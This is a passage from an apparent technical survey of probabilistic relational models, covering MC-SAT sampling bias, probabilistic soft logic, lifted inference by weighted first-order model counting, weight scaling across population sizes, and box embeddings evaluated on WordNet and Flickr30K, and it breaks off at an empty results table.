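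The proof assumes that step 3 is uniform, but the implementations do not ensure this because they use SampleSAT, which mixes WalkSAT moves with random moves intended to spread the samples out. Ermon, Gomes and Selman (2012), in *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle*, point out that SampleSAT can favour some solutions over others by an arbitrarily large factor, however long it runs. They still consider SampleSAT useful in practice, because methods that eventually sample uniformly often need exponential time to do so.

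Gribkoff and Suciu (2016), in *SlimShot*, conclude that MC-SAT "may not converge at all". They tested it on a network about smoking and friendship with 100 people and 10,200 events, for which they could compute exact answers. After 10,000 samples, Alchemy's worst estimate of the probability that someone smokes was off by 9 per cent of the true value. Tuffy's worst was off by 229 per cent, more than three times the true value. Gribkoff had found that Tuffy's version of SampleSAT left out the random moves, and a corrected version reduced the error to 18 per cent. Most of Tuffy's error therefore came from a programming fault rather than from MC-SAT itself, but a user without the exact answers would have had no warning of it.

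Gribkoff and Suciu's own system, SlimShot, had a maximum error of 3 per cent on the same query. It samples only some of the predicates and computes the rest exactly, so it can guarantee a limit on the error. But it has no advantage over naive sampling on a rule such as "friends of friends are friends", where every event comes from the same predicate.

Another remedy is to replace SampleSAT with a more uniform sampler. Ermon and colleagues build solutions by fixing a few events at a time and using a complete solver to check that each partial solution can still be finished. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* describes another sampler designed to produce nearly uniform solutions. Such samplers require a lot of computation inside MC-SAT because it keeps a different set of clauses at every step. For 10,000 events, with the settings Ermon and colleagues use to illustrate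 near-uniformity, their method would need on the order of two million solver calls for each new world.

Even checking a single world can be slow. *Just Count the Satisfied Groundings* (Venugopal, Sarkhel and Gogate, 2015) identifies counting a rule's true groundings in the current world as the main bottleneck in WalkSAT-style search and in MC-SAT. For the shared-author rule, checking every grounding takes five billion checks. However, an author with *a* papers in a category and *b* papers outside it violates the rule *a* × *b* times for that category, and counting *a* and *b* for each author and category takes only about five million checks. Venugopal and colleagues generalize this saving by treating the count as a query on a small graphical model with one node per variable of the rule. The count is fast if that model has low treewidth.

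### Learning the weights

Users can set the weights by hand or fit them to data by repeatedly comparing actual and predicted counts, as described in the first section. Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 citation clauses are true in the data, but the model predicts 90,000. The program raises the weight of the citation rule. This changes the probabilities of the categories, which changes the predictions for every other rule that mentions categories, so the program has to run inference again before the next adjustment. If each round of inference takes an hour, a hundred adjustments take about four days.

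The program has less to compute when the user knows in advance which facts will be available, such as authors and citations, because it can treat those facts as given and sum only over the unknown events. Domingos and Lowd describe two ways to approximate the predicted counts in this setting. One takes them from the most probable world, and the other averages them over a few samples from a method such as MC-SAT, so any bias in the sampler also affects the weights.

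Weights learned on a small database may behave differently on a large one. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) studies a rule that penalises individuals with more than a certain number of links. In a small population, a high enough weight makes it almost certain that everyone obeys the rule, but for any fixed weight, that probability tends to zero as the population grows. This may be because worlds with only a few violations become so numerous that together they outweigh the worlds with none.

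In *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) call the effect of weights across domain sizes "poorly understood". Domingos and Lowd, however, report that Markov logic networks are quite robust in practice, largely because the number of relations per individual varies much less than the number of individuals. The two views are compatible, since a few exceptions in a large population need not change the predictions for most of its members.

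### Probabilistic soft logic

LINQS's *Introduction to Probabilistic Soft Logic* explains that in probabilistic soft logic (PSL), an event can have any truth value from 0 to 1. This makes the search for the most probable state much easier. Rules have weights, as in Markov logic, but a state can partially violate a rule.

Suppose paper A cites paper B, and "A is about databases" has the value 0.9 while "B is about databases" has 0.4. Under the citation rule, B's value should be at least as high as A's. It falls short by 0.5, so with weight 2 the penalty is 1. If B's value rises to 0.9 or more, the penalty is zero. Each penalty is zero while its rule is satisfied, then grows in proportion to the shortfall or its square. Sums of such functions are convex, so a state that no small change can improve is the best overall. An optimiser can therefore find the best state in polynomial time, whereas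 WalkSAT may get stuck. PSL still has to ground its rules, so the number of clauses remains a problem.

The main loss is that truth values are not probabilities, so a value of 0.4 in the best state does not mean a 40 per cent chance. Domingos and Lowd add that many weak pieces of evidence do not combine into strong evidence in PSL, even when they are independent. If ten papers each have the value 0.6 for databases and all cite paper B, the citation rule is fully satisfied once B reaches 0.6, and nothing raises B's value further. In probability theory, ten independent pieces of evidence that each favour databases by odds of 3 to 2 multiply to odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 0.98.

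### Systems in 2025 and 2026

Several open-source systems are still available, but the main ones show little recent development. ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to *LoMRF*, a Markov logic system written in Scala, to September 2024. The newest release of *Probabilistic Soft Logic* in LINQS's news feed is version 2.3.0, from January 2023. Python users can install *pracmln* from PyPI for both learning and inference. Fang, Liu and Cai built MLN4KB, a Baidu package for knowledge bases that is more than 1,000 times faster than earlier engines on some data sets.

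Researchers still use and study Markov logic. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) applies it to recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) studies a variant in which neural networks replace hand-written rules, and reports that existing implementations still depend on forms of Gibbs sampling, which works poorly with nearly hard rules. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) is part of the research on exact inference methods that use the rules directly, without grounding them.

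## Friends and smokers: exact counting by symmetry in a growing population

Programs that ground their rules may have to store millions of clauses, and a sampler such as MC-SAT then gives answers of uncertain accuracy. Lifted inference computes exact answers without grounding the rules. It works when individuals are interchangeable, meaning that the same rules and known facts apply to all of them. Many possible worlds then have the same weight, so a program can count them as a group.

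The usual example is the rule that friends have the same smoking habits:

Friends(x, y) ⇒ (Smokes(x) ⇔ Smokes(y)).

### Grouping worlds by the number of smokers

For n people there are n smoking events and n² friendship events, because the rule allows one-sided friendships and people who are their own friends. With 100 people, there are 10,100 events and about 10³⁰⁴⁰ worlds. Variable elimination does not help, because every pair of people shares a ground clause. This links each smoking event to every other, so the largest table would have at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

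Suppose instead that we fix which k people smoke. The friendships are then independent of one another. Write W for eʷ, where w is the weight of the rule. Two people with the same habit satisfy the rule whether or not they are friends, so their friendship event contributes W + W = 2W. Two people with different habits satisfy it only if they are not friends, so their event contributes W + 1. The product of these factors depends on how many people smoke but not on who they are, which gives

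Z = the sum over k from 0 to n of C(n, k) × (2W)^(k² + (n−k)²) × (W + 1)^(2k(n−k)).

For 100 people, the sum has 101 terms. For two people and W = 3 (a weight of about 1.10), it has three:

| Smokers | Ways to choose them | Total weight of these worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6⁴ = 1,296 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 6² × 4² = 1,152 |
| 2 | 1 | 6⁴ = 1,296 |

Z is 3,744, and the probability that the two people have the same habit is 2,592 / 3,744, or about 0.69. Conditional queries work the same way. Anna smokes in all the worlds with two smokers and, by symmetry, in half of those with one. If she smokes, the probability that Bob does too is 1,296 / (1,296 + 576), also about 0.69.

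### Weighted first-order model counting

Weighted first-order model counting generalizes this calculation. Its input is a sentence of first-order logic, the number of individuals, and, for each predicate, one weight for true events and another for false events. The weight of a world is the product of the weights of its events. The weighted count is the total weight of the worlds in which the sentence is true. If every weight is 1, this is the number of such worlds.

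A sentence is either true or false in a world, but a world can break a Markov logic rule and still count, with a lower weight. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) reviews a way to translate such rules into sentences that must be true. For the friends rule, we add a new predicate, Exempt(x, y), and require that every x and y either satisfy Exempt(x, y) or obey the rule. A true Exempt event has weight 1 / (W − 1), which is ½ when W = 3, and a false one has weight 1.

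If a pair breaks the rule, Exempt must be true, so the pair gets a factor of ½. If the pair obeys the rule, Exempt can be true or false, so the factor is ½ + 1 = 3/2. The ratio is 3 to 1, as in the original network. For two people, the weighted count is 234 instead of 3,744, because the translation halves the factor for each of the four ground clauses. Probabilities do not change, so the probability that the two people have the same habit is still 162/234, or 0.69. A rule with W below 1 gives Exempt a negative weight, which has no meaning as a probability but still gives correct results.

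Beame and colleagues also give a formula for the sentence "some x and y satisfy R(x), S(x, y) and T(y)". If R(x) means that x has a cold, S(x, y) that x visits y, and T(y) that y is frail, the sentence is true when someone with a cold visits someone frail. The worlds in which this does not happen are easier to count. If k of the n people have colds and m are frail, km visits must not take place and the other n² − km are unrestricted. For each k and m, there are therefore C(n, k) × C(n, m) × 2^(n² − km) such worlds.

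For two individuals there are eight events and 256 worlds. The table shows how many of them contain no such visit.

| | None frail | One frail | Both frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colds | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| One cold | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Two colds | 16 | 8 | 1 |

The entries add up to 161, so the sentence is true in the other 95 worlds. For 100 individuals, the same method adds 10,201 terms instead of going through 2¹⁰²⁰⁰ worlds. This requires all events of one predicate to have the same weight. If each possible visit could have its own weight, the problem would be #P-hard.

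### Why two variables are enough for a fast method

A similar calculation works for every sentence with at most two variables. *Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (Zou, Mai and colleagues, 2025) explains it in terms of cells. A cell is a complete description of one individual taken alone, such as "smokes and is not their own friend". Once we have assigned everyone to a cell, each pair of individuals contributes a factor that depends only on their two cells, and no two pairs share an undecided event. The total therefore depends only on how many individuals are in each cell. Sentences that contain "there exists" need a preliminary step that removes these words without changing the weighted count.

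With p cells, the number of ways to divide n individuals among them grows as nᵖ⁻¹, which is polynomial in n but can still be large. Three predicates that apply to single individuals give eight cells, and 100 individuals can be divided among these in about 26 billion ways. Each further predicate can double the number of cells. Beame and colleagues show that the counting problem is #P-complete when the sentence is part of the input, even if it has only two variables. The fast method is therefore suited to a fixed set of rules and a growing population.

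Even this problem can be hard when the sentence has three variables. With the sentence and weights fixed, the only input is the number n, so each population size gives just one question. #P-hardness is a poor fit for such problems, and Leslie Valiant defined a separate class for them, #P₁. It contains the counting problems whose only input is a number n and whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time polynomial in n. A problem is #P₁-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P₁.

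Beame and colleagues proved that counting the models of some three-variable sentences is #P₁-hard. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (Kuang, Kůla and colleagues, 2025) notes that if every problem in #P₁ could be solved in polynomial time, then E = NE would hold, which is an exponential-time counterpart of P = NP.

The theorem shows that some three-variable sentences are hard, but not that all of them are. Its proof uses a sentence that encodes the steps of a computation, not "friends of friends are friends", which also needs three variables. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (Kuusisto and Lutz, 2018) classifies sentences by the quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") at their start. All sentences with up to two quantifiers are easy, but every pattern of three or more includes some hard sentences.

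### Orders and counting

Some useful relations seem to need a third variable. For example, stating that "older than" is transitive takes three variables: if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. Researchers avoid the third variable by building the order into the algorithm. It adds individuals one at a time, from oldest to youngest, and records the total weight so far for each way of dividing them among cells. Each new individual is younger than everyone already added, so the factor for each new pair can depend on who is older.

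Zou and colleagues also made the algorithm store the cell of the last individual it added, so that rules can refer to the immediate predecessor, as in a model where each day's weather depends on the day before. An earlier method for rules about the second predecessor could barely handle four individuals, while the new one handled hundreds. Storing the cells of the last k individuals extends the method to a grid with k rows and any number of columns, as long as k is fixed. This matches the treewidth result that a long grid is easy if it is narrow.

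The table lists what two-variable sentences can include. A successor relation links each individual only to the next one in an order.

| Addition to two-variable sentences | Time as the population grows |
|---|---|
| Exact counts, such as "has three friends" | Polynomial |
| Counts by remainder, such as "has an even number of friends" | Polynomial |
| Exact counts, one order and its successor relations | Polynomial |
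| The same, plus the successor relation of a second order | Polynomial |
| Two full orders | #P₁-hard |
| Two relations without cycles | #P₁-hard |

The results on orders come from Kuang and colleagues and from *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*. Kuang and colleagues prove hardness by using two orders to arrange the individuals in a grid. Each individual acts as a tile that must match its neighbours, and the number of valid tilings equals the number of ways a certain computation can succeed. Earlier proofs about whether any solution exists could use arrangements that only resembled a grid. Kuang and colleagues had to construct a true grid because counting requires an exact correspondence between worlds and tilings.

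*A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic with Counting* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) proves the result about remainders. Listing the cases "zero friends, or two, or four" does not work, because the list grows with the population. The paper also reduces the time for exact counts. One of its examples is a rule that people adopt a behaviour exactly when at least k of their friends have. The running time is a power of n, and the exponent grows in proportion to k, rather than with the square of k as in the best earlier method.

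### Facts about named individuals

Most applications of Markov logic start from known facts about particular people or papers. If we learn who smokes, the smokers are still interchangeable with each other, and so are the non-smokers. Van den Broeck and Davis proved that inference still takes polynomial time when each fact is about a single individual.

Facts about pairs are different because they may give each person a unique position in the network. *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (Kůla, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no two linked people may both belong to a certain group. If the links are unknown, the number of worlds is a short sum over the size k of the group, with terms C(n, k) × 2^(n² − k²). If the links are known, the number of worlds is the number of sets of people with no links among them. In the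 paper's network of four people, with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 1–4, there are seven such sets. Counting such sets in an arbitrary network is #P-hard.

In the citation databases, by contrast, known facts made inference easier by removing most of the clauses. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2013) report in *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference* that some researchers cite the lack of symmetry in real data as a reason to reject lifted inference altogether. Lifted inference remains useful for learning weights, where the hardest step is often computing the partition function with no facts given. Other work, such as *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026), excludes facts about pairs.

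Van den Broeck and Darwiche showed that some sets of facts about pairs are harmless even when they are large. Their example is a table of zeros and ones, which we can read as a record of who follows whom online:

| Follows | Anna | Bob | Chris | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chris | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three blocks cover all the ones. Anna and Bob both follow Anna and Bob, Bob and Dana both follow Anna and Dana, and Chris follows Chris. Each block has a list of followers and a list of the people they follow, and whether someone is on a list is a fact about that person alone. The 16 facts about pairs become 24 facts about individuals, which lifted inference can handle.

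The Boolean rank of the table is the smallest number of blocks that exactly covers all the ones, which is three here. Van den Broeck and Darwiche proved that inference takes polynomial time if the Boolean rank stays below a fixed limit as the population grows. But the time can be exponential in the rank, and tables from real data usually have nearly the highest rank possible, so Van den Broeck and Darwiche proposed replacing the facts with a similar table of lower rank. In the example, dropping the third block reduces the rank to two and makes one of the 16 facts wrong, because the table no longer shows that Chris follows Chris.

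Kůla and colleagues found another harmless case. Inference on two-variable sentences takes polynomial time if the graph linking individuals with a known relation between them has a treewidth below a fixed limit. This covers cases that Boolean rank does not. When each of 100 people follows only the next one, the treewidth is 1, but the rank is 99 because every link needs its own block. Boolean rank also covers cases that treewidth does not, such as when everyone follows everyone, which gives a rank of 1 and a treewidth of 99. A real social network may well have both a high rank and a high treewidth.

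### The same weights in a larger population

Fixed weights can also imply different probabilities in populations of different sizes, a problem that faster inference cannot solve. In the smoking example with W = 3, the probability that everyone has the same habit is 0.69 for two people, 0.79 for five and 0.99 for ten. Each additional person adds clauses that make a mixed population less probable.

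A simpler formula, Q ∧ R(x), makes the cause easier to see. Let Q mean that there is an epidemic and R(x) that x has a fever, and give the formula a weight of 0.1. If Q is false, the formula is false for everyone, so each person contributes 1 + 1 = 2. If Q is true, each person contributes 1 + e⁰·¹, or about 2.105. Therefore

P(Q) = 2.105ⁿ / (2.105ⁿ + 2ⁿ).

P(Q) is about 0.63 for 10 individuals and 0.99 for 100. The probability of an epidemic therefore rises with the size of the population, even with no evidence about any individual. With a smaller weight, the same rise takes a larger population. At a weight of 0.01, P(Q) reaches 0.99 at 1,000 people.

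The problem matters when people learn weights from a sample to save time. *Probabilities of the third type* (Weitkämper, 2022) gives an example using relational logistic regression, a directed relative of Markov logic. In this model, the probability of Q(y) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a weight times the number of individuals for which R is true. Suppose R and Q are each true for 100 of 1,000 individuals, and each true for 10 individuals in a sample of 100. The weight that fits the sample is about −0.22. In the full population, this weight gives Q(y) a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 0.1.

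*Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) proves that even a tiny weight on a rule can transform the behavior of a large network. One of its theorems applies to many rules with more variables than any predicate has arguments. For example, "friends of friends are friends" has three variables, but its predicate takes only two arguments, so there are n³ ground clauses and only n² friendship events. The penalty for breaking a fixed share of the clauses therefore grows faster than the logarithm of the number of worlds, and eventually outweighs any numerical advantage of the rule-breaking worlds.

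The theorem implies that with a weight of 0.01 and 10,000 people, almost certainly no more than about 0.7 per cent of the clauses are false. With a weight of zero, about 12.5 per cent would be false. A user who chose 0.01 to express a slight tendency would therefore get a rule with very few exceptions.

In other networks, the weights have no influence on some probabilities in the limit. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021) proves this for the rule R(x) ⇒ P. As the population grows, the probability of P tends to 1 and that of R(x) to ½, whatever positive weight the rule has. But the 2025 analysis also identifies networks whose weights keep their influence. If the only predicate is "x has the flu" and the rules have no quantifiers, the share of people with flu settles near one of a few values as the population grows,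 and the weights determine those values.

### Scaling the weights

One remedy is to let the weights change with population size. Jain, Barthels and Beetz proposed learning this change from several databases of different sizes. *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a fixed formula, which divides a rule's weight by the largest number of its ground clauses that any single event can appear in. In the epidemic example, Q appears in n clauses and each R(x) in one, so the weight is divided by n.

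The table compares a fixed weight of 0.1 with a scaled weight of 1/n, which is also 0.1 for 10 people.

| People | P(Q), fixed | P(R(x)) if Q is true, fixed | P(Q), scaled | P(R(x)) if Q is true, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.525 | 0.63 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.525 | 0.62 | 0.502 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.62 | 0.500 |

Scaling keeps the probability of an epidemic steady, but in a large population it nearly removes the connection between the epidemic and any one person's fever. The probability of a fever is 0.5 without an epidemic, and an epidemic hardly changes it.

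Weitkämper found the same trade-off in other rules. In the formula P ∧ Q(x) ∧ R(x, y), the probability of Q(x) tends to 1 if the weight is positive and fixed, and to ½ if the weight is divided by n². That divisor is too large for Q(x), which appears in only n clauses, while P appears in n². No single divisor suits every event in such a rule. A compromise such as the geometric mean would slow the drift towards extreme values but not stop it.

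Mittal and colleagues tested their scaled version of Markov logic on artificial data about friends and smokers. They learned weights from populations of 20 to 100 people and made predictions for populations of 50 to 1,000, given all the friendships and half of the smoking habits. Ordinary Markov logic and the method of Jain and his co-authors became much less accurate in the larger populations, while the scaled version lost much less accuracy.

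The synthetic data favoured scaling because the average number of friends grew with the population. People were friends with probability 0.8 within their own group and 0.1 outside it, so an average person had about 16 friends in a population of 100 and about 120 in a population of 1,000. If people had roughly the same number of friends in a city as in a town, dividing the weight by the population would make friends' influence too weak. Domingos and Lowd consider ordinary Markov logic robust mainly because of such cases.

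According to the 2025 analysis, no known scaling always preserves the influence of the weights, and it is unclear what would make one scaling the right one. The subject matter can sometimes settle whether to scale at all. In Weitkämper's example, the risk of infection from a mosquito bite depends on the proportion of mosquitoes that carry the disease, so doubling the number of mosquitoes should not change it. A person's risk over a summer also depends on the number of bites, so a model of that risk would need counts as well as proportions.

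Scaling is easier in directed models because each rule affects the probability of only one kind of event, so there is only one number of connections to divide by. In the example with the sample of 100 individuals, using the proportion of individuals that satisfy R instead of their number gives a weight of about −22, which fits the sample and the full population equally well. Weitkämper proved that, in scaled relational logistic regression, the probabilities in very large populations still depend on the weights, and gave an algorithm that computes these probabilities in time that does not grow with the population.

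However, these directed models cannot represent some kinds of mutual influence. If Anna having the flu makes Bob more likely to have it, and vice versa, a Markov logic network can express this with the single predicate "has the flu", but a directed model whose arrows run between predicates cannot, because an arrow from "has the flu" to itself would be a cycle.

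## WordNet and Flickr: events as boxes in a vector space

Lifted inference can handle large populations because their members are interchangeable, but words like "dog", "plant" and "cactus" each have their own relations to thousands of other words. Embeddings, which represent each event with a vector or region of fixed size, do not need events to be interchangeable.

WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts from general to specific, is a common test case. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) uses a version with 82,192 concepts. It contains 838,073 pairs in which one concept is a kind of the other, directly or through intermediate concepts.

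### Order embeddings

An order embedding gives each concept a vector of non-negative numbers. The model treats a dog as a kind of animal if every coordinate of "dog" is at least as large as the same coordinate of "animal". Suppose "animal" is (1, 2), "dog" is (3, 2.5) and "plant" is (0.5, 3). Then a dog is an animal, since 3 ≥ 1 and 2.5 ≥ 2, but not a plant, since 2.5 < 3. If "poodle" has larger coordinates than "dog", it also has larger coordinates than "animal", so the model doesn't have to learn that "is a kind of" is transitive.

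The penalty for a pair is the sum of its squared shortfalls. For "a dog is a plant", the only shortfall is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. Training adjusts the vectors to push the penalty towards zero for true pairs and above a fixed margin for false ones.

Vendrov and colleagues withheld 4,000 true pairs and created false ones by replacing one concept in a true pair with a random concept. With 50 numbers per concept, the model classified 90.6 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Applying transitivity to the known pairs, with no learning, gave 88.2 per cent. Replacing the penalty with a symmetric measure of similarity reduced the model's accuracy to 84.2 per cent.

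They also placed photographs in the same kind of space, below the captions that describe them. Given a caption and 1,000 photographs, the model ranked the right photograph first 37.9 per cent of the time. When they put photographs above captions instead, this fell to 12.3 per cent.

### From an order to probabilities

An order embedding can express that a dog is an animal, but not that a person on a beach is probably outdoors. Lai and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Learning to Predict Denotational Probabilities For Modeling Entailment*, turned the vectors into probabilities. An event with vector x has probability

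P(x) = exp(−(x₁ + … + x_d)).

The same formula gives the joint probability of two events when applied to the vector that has the larger of their two values in each coordinate.

If x = (0.5, 0.7) and y = (0.9, 0.2), then P(x) = exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30 and P(y) = exp(−1.1) ≈ 0.33. The larger values in each coordinate are 0.9 and 0.7, so the joint probability is exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.20. If the events were independent, it would be exp(−2.3) ≈ 0.10.

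The joint probability of two events is never lower than it would be if they were independent. Because the values are non-negative, the larger of the two values in each coordinate is at most their sum, so the total of the larger values is at most the total of all the values in x and y. Since exp(−s) falls as s rises, P(x and y) ≥ P(x) × P(y). Learning that something is a plant can therefore never lower the probability that it is a dog. The two sides are equal only if at least one of the two values in each coordinate is zero, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

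We can see why by drawing x and y as rectangles in the unit square, both with a corner at the top right of the square. The rectangle for x has sides e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61 and e⁻⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.50, and the one for y has sides 0.41 and 0.82. Their areas are the two probabilities. Because the rectangles share a corner, their overlap has the shorter side in each direction, and its area is 0.41 × 0.50 ≈ 0.20. Vilnis and colleagues proved that replacing the exponential with other functions does not help, as long as the model measures each coordinate separately.

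### Boxes

Their solution was to stop fixing the rectangles to the corner. In a box embedding, an event has a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. The volume of the box is the event's probability, and the volume of the overlap between two boxes is their joint probability.

Let a = [0, 0.6] × [0, 0.5] and b = [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.6], where the area of each box is the event's probability. Both areas are 0.30. The boxes overlap in [0.5, 0.6] × [0, 0.5], so the probability that both events are true is 0.05, compared with 0.09 if they were independent. The probability of a given b is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17, so learning that b is true lowers the probability of a from 0.30. If a ended at 0.5 instead of 0.6 in the first dimension, the events would be mutually exclusive.

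The boxes define a full joint distribution over the events. A point drawn at random from the unit square, or from a cube of more dimensions, makes an event true if it lies in that event's box. Each point therefore gives one possible world, and the probability of a world is the volume of the region that produces it. These volumes cannot be negative and they add up to 1, so the probabilities are coherent wherever the boxes are placed.

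### Coherent but inaccurate

The first experiment used an invented hierarchy of 19 concepts, such as plants, cacti, snakes and grizzly bears. Vilnis and colleagues gave each concept a two-dimensional box, for a total of 76 numbers. They trained the boxes on the probability of each concept and on conditional probabilities for pairs of concepts.

| Given | Probability of "plant" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
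| Green | 0.37 |
| Snake | 0.00 |
| Cactus | 0.78 |
| American, cactus | 0.85 |

The model's probabilities are also sensible for queries about more than two concepts. The probability that something is a deer is 0.12 with no evidence, 0.50 given that it is an animal, and 0.80 given that it is a herbivorous animal that is neither white nor a rabbit.

The table also contains a clear error. Every cactus is a plant, so the probability of "plant" given "cactus" should be 1, but the model gives 0.78. The probabilities are still consistent with one another. The probability of "cactus" is 0.10, so the joint probability is 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.078. The probability of "plant" is 0.20 and the probability of "cactus" given "plant" is 0.39, which gives the same joint probability, 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.078. Coherence ensures this consistency, but accuracy depends on where training puts the boxes.

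### The WordNet test

For WordNet, the researchers used boxes with 50 dimensions, or 100 numbers per concept, and the same test pairs as before. They set each concept's probability to the share of all concepts that lie below it in the hierarchy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transitivity alone | 88.2% |
| Order embeddings | 90.6% |
| Probabilistic order embeddings, 50 numbers per concept | 91.6% |
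| Probabilistic order embeddings, 100 numbers per concept | 91.7% |
| Boxes | 92.2% |
| Boxes, with added conditional probabilities | 92.3% |

The added conditional probabilities came from counting how often two concepts were both ancestors of the same most specific concept. A method that represents concepts as bell curves also reached 92.3 per cent, although it was trained on different false pairs.

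Boxes are only half a percentage point more accurate than probabilistic order embeddings of equal size. With a few thousand test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 92 per cent is about 0.3 to 0.4 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Random false pairs are also easy to reject, because two randomly chosen concepts are usually unrelated. The pairs to which the box model assigned negative correlations, such as "craftsman" and "shark" or "homogenized milk" and "apple juice", are better evidence that it learned something new.

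### The Flickr test

The second data set comes from Flickr30K, a collection of 30,000 photographs with five captions each. Lai and Hockenmaier treat each photograph as a possible world. The probability of a phrase is the share of photographs it describes, and the joint probability of two phrases is the share that both describe.

Few photographs share a full caption, so simple rules shorten the captions into more general phrases. "Woman jog on beach" gives "woman jog", "person jog" and "beach", each of which also describes other photographs. The rules produced 271,062 phrases that each describe at least ten training photographs, and 45 million pairs of phrases that share a photograph. Lai and Hockenmaier added two million pairs that never share a photograph, even though both phrases are common enough that one would expect them to share one.

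A neural network reads the words of a phrase in order and computes its vector, rather than storing one for each phrase, so the model can handle phrases that were not in the training data. Vilnis and colleagues changed the network to compute a box instead. The test data contained 4.6 million pairs, each with at least one new phrase. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and true conditional probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

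| Test pairs | Probabilistic order embeddings, published | Probabilistic order embeddings, rerun | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.967 |
| Both phrases new | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.957 |
| At least one word new | 0.696 | 0.854 | 0.900 |

The rerun is the fairer comparison, because the box researchers' test data for the last two rows differed slightly from the original. Against the rerun, the gain from boxes on pairs with a new word is 0.046 instead of 0.204. That row is also the least certain, since the original test had only about 3,100 such pairs. The boxes improved most on small conditional probabilities, where the ability to represent negative correlation should matter.

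The original model did worse on longer sentences. After Lai and Hockenmaier trained it further on pairs of full sentences, its median predicted probability was 0.72 when the first sentence implied the second and 0.19 when the first contradicted the second. But given two women drinking at a bar, the model assigned a probability of 0.79 to "Three women are at a bar."

### Did boxes go beyond the reach of graphical models?

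Vilnis and colleagues cite both experiments as examples of their method reaching hundreds of thousands of events. Flickr has that many, with 271,062 phrases, but WordNet has only about 82,000 concepts. (It does have more than 800,000 pairs.)

Their result tables compare boxes with other embeddings and with transitivity, but not with any Bayesian or Markov network. The experiments therefore show that boxes can be trained at this scale, but not how well a graphical model would have done.

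For WordNet, such a comparison looks feasible. Chow and Liu's method for learning a tree would have had to compare about 3.4 billion pairs of concepts, which an ordinary computer can do. A sparse graph would also suit the data, since a later version of the hierarchy has 82,114 concepts and 84,363 direct links, only about 2,250 more than a tree would need.

The Flickr test favours embeddings for a different reason. Every test pair contains a phrase absent from training, and a Bayesian network with a fixed list of events has no variable for a new phrase. The embeddings' advantage comes from the neural network that processes the phrase's words, and boxes are a convenient form for its output.

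Training scales well because each step uses only a few pairs of events. Updating one pair of WordNet concepts involves 200 numbers, however many other concepts there are. No step has to compute a partition function or check a graph for cycles.

### When moving a box changes nothing

The training method repeatedly makes small changes that bring the predicted probabilities closer to the targets. This fails when no small change affects the predictions. For example, two events that should often occur together might have the boxes [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] in one dimension. Their overlap is zero, and it stays zero if either box moves slightly.

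For disjoint boxes, Vilnis and colleagues replaced the joint probability with the sum of the two boxes' volumes minus the volume of the smallest box that encloses both. Here this gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. This value is negative, so it cannot be a probability, but it rises as the boxes approach each other, so the training method can use it to determine which way to move them.

Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* that disjoint boxes are only one of the problem cases. If one box lies well inside another, moving either one slightly leaves the overlap unchanged. The same happens when a wide, flat box crosses a tall, narrow one. When an earlier method was trained to reduce the overlap between crossed boxes, it made both boxes thinner instead of moving them apart.

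Their remedy makes the edges of the boxes uncertain. Each edge follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, and the model uses the expected volume of the overlap. The lower edge of an overlap is the larger of two lower edges, and the larger of two such Gumbel variables again follows a Gumbel distribution. The overlap of two Gumbel boxes is therefore another Gumbel box, and its expected volume has an exact formula. In practice, they approximate the expected length of a side as

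β × log(1 + exp(x/β − 2γ)),

where x is the distance between the centres of the two edge distributions, β sets how uncertain the edges are, and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. With β = 0.1, the disjoint boxes above have an expected overlap of about 0.004. Moving the first box 0.1 to the right raises this to 0.011, so the training method now receives a signal.

Gumbel boxes lose some precision. If two of them have the same limits, [0, 0.4], and β = 0.1, the conditional probability of one given the other is only about 0.6, because their edges vary independently. The formula also allows edges to fall outside the unit cube, so the volumes are only approximately probabilities.

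Dasgupta and colleagues used trees to test how much training improved. Any tree fits into one dimension as nested intervals, so a bad result means that training failed to find a solution that exists. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and ½ if it always comes second.

| Tree | Dimensions | Earlier smoothed boxes | Gumbel boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
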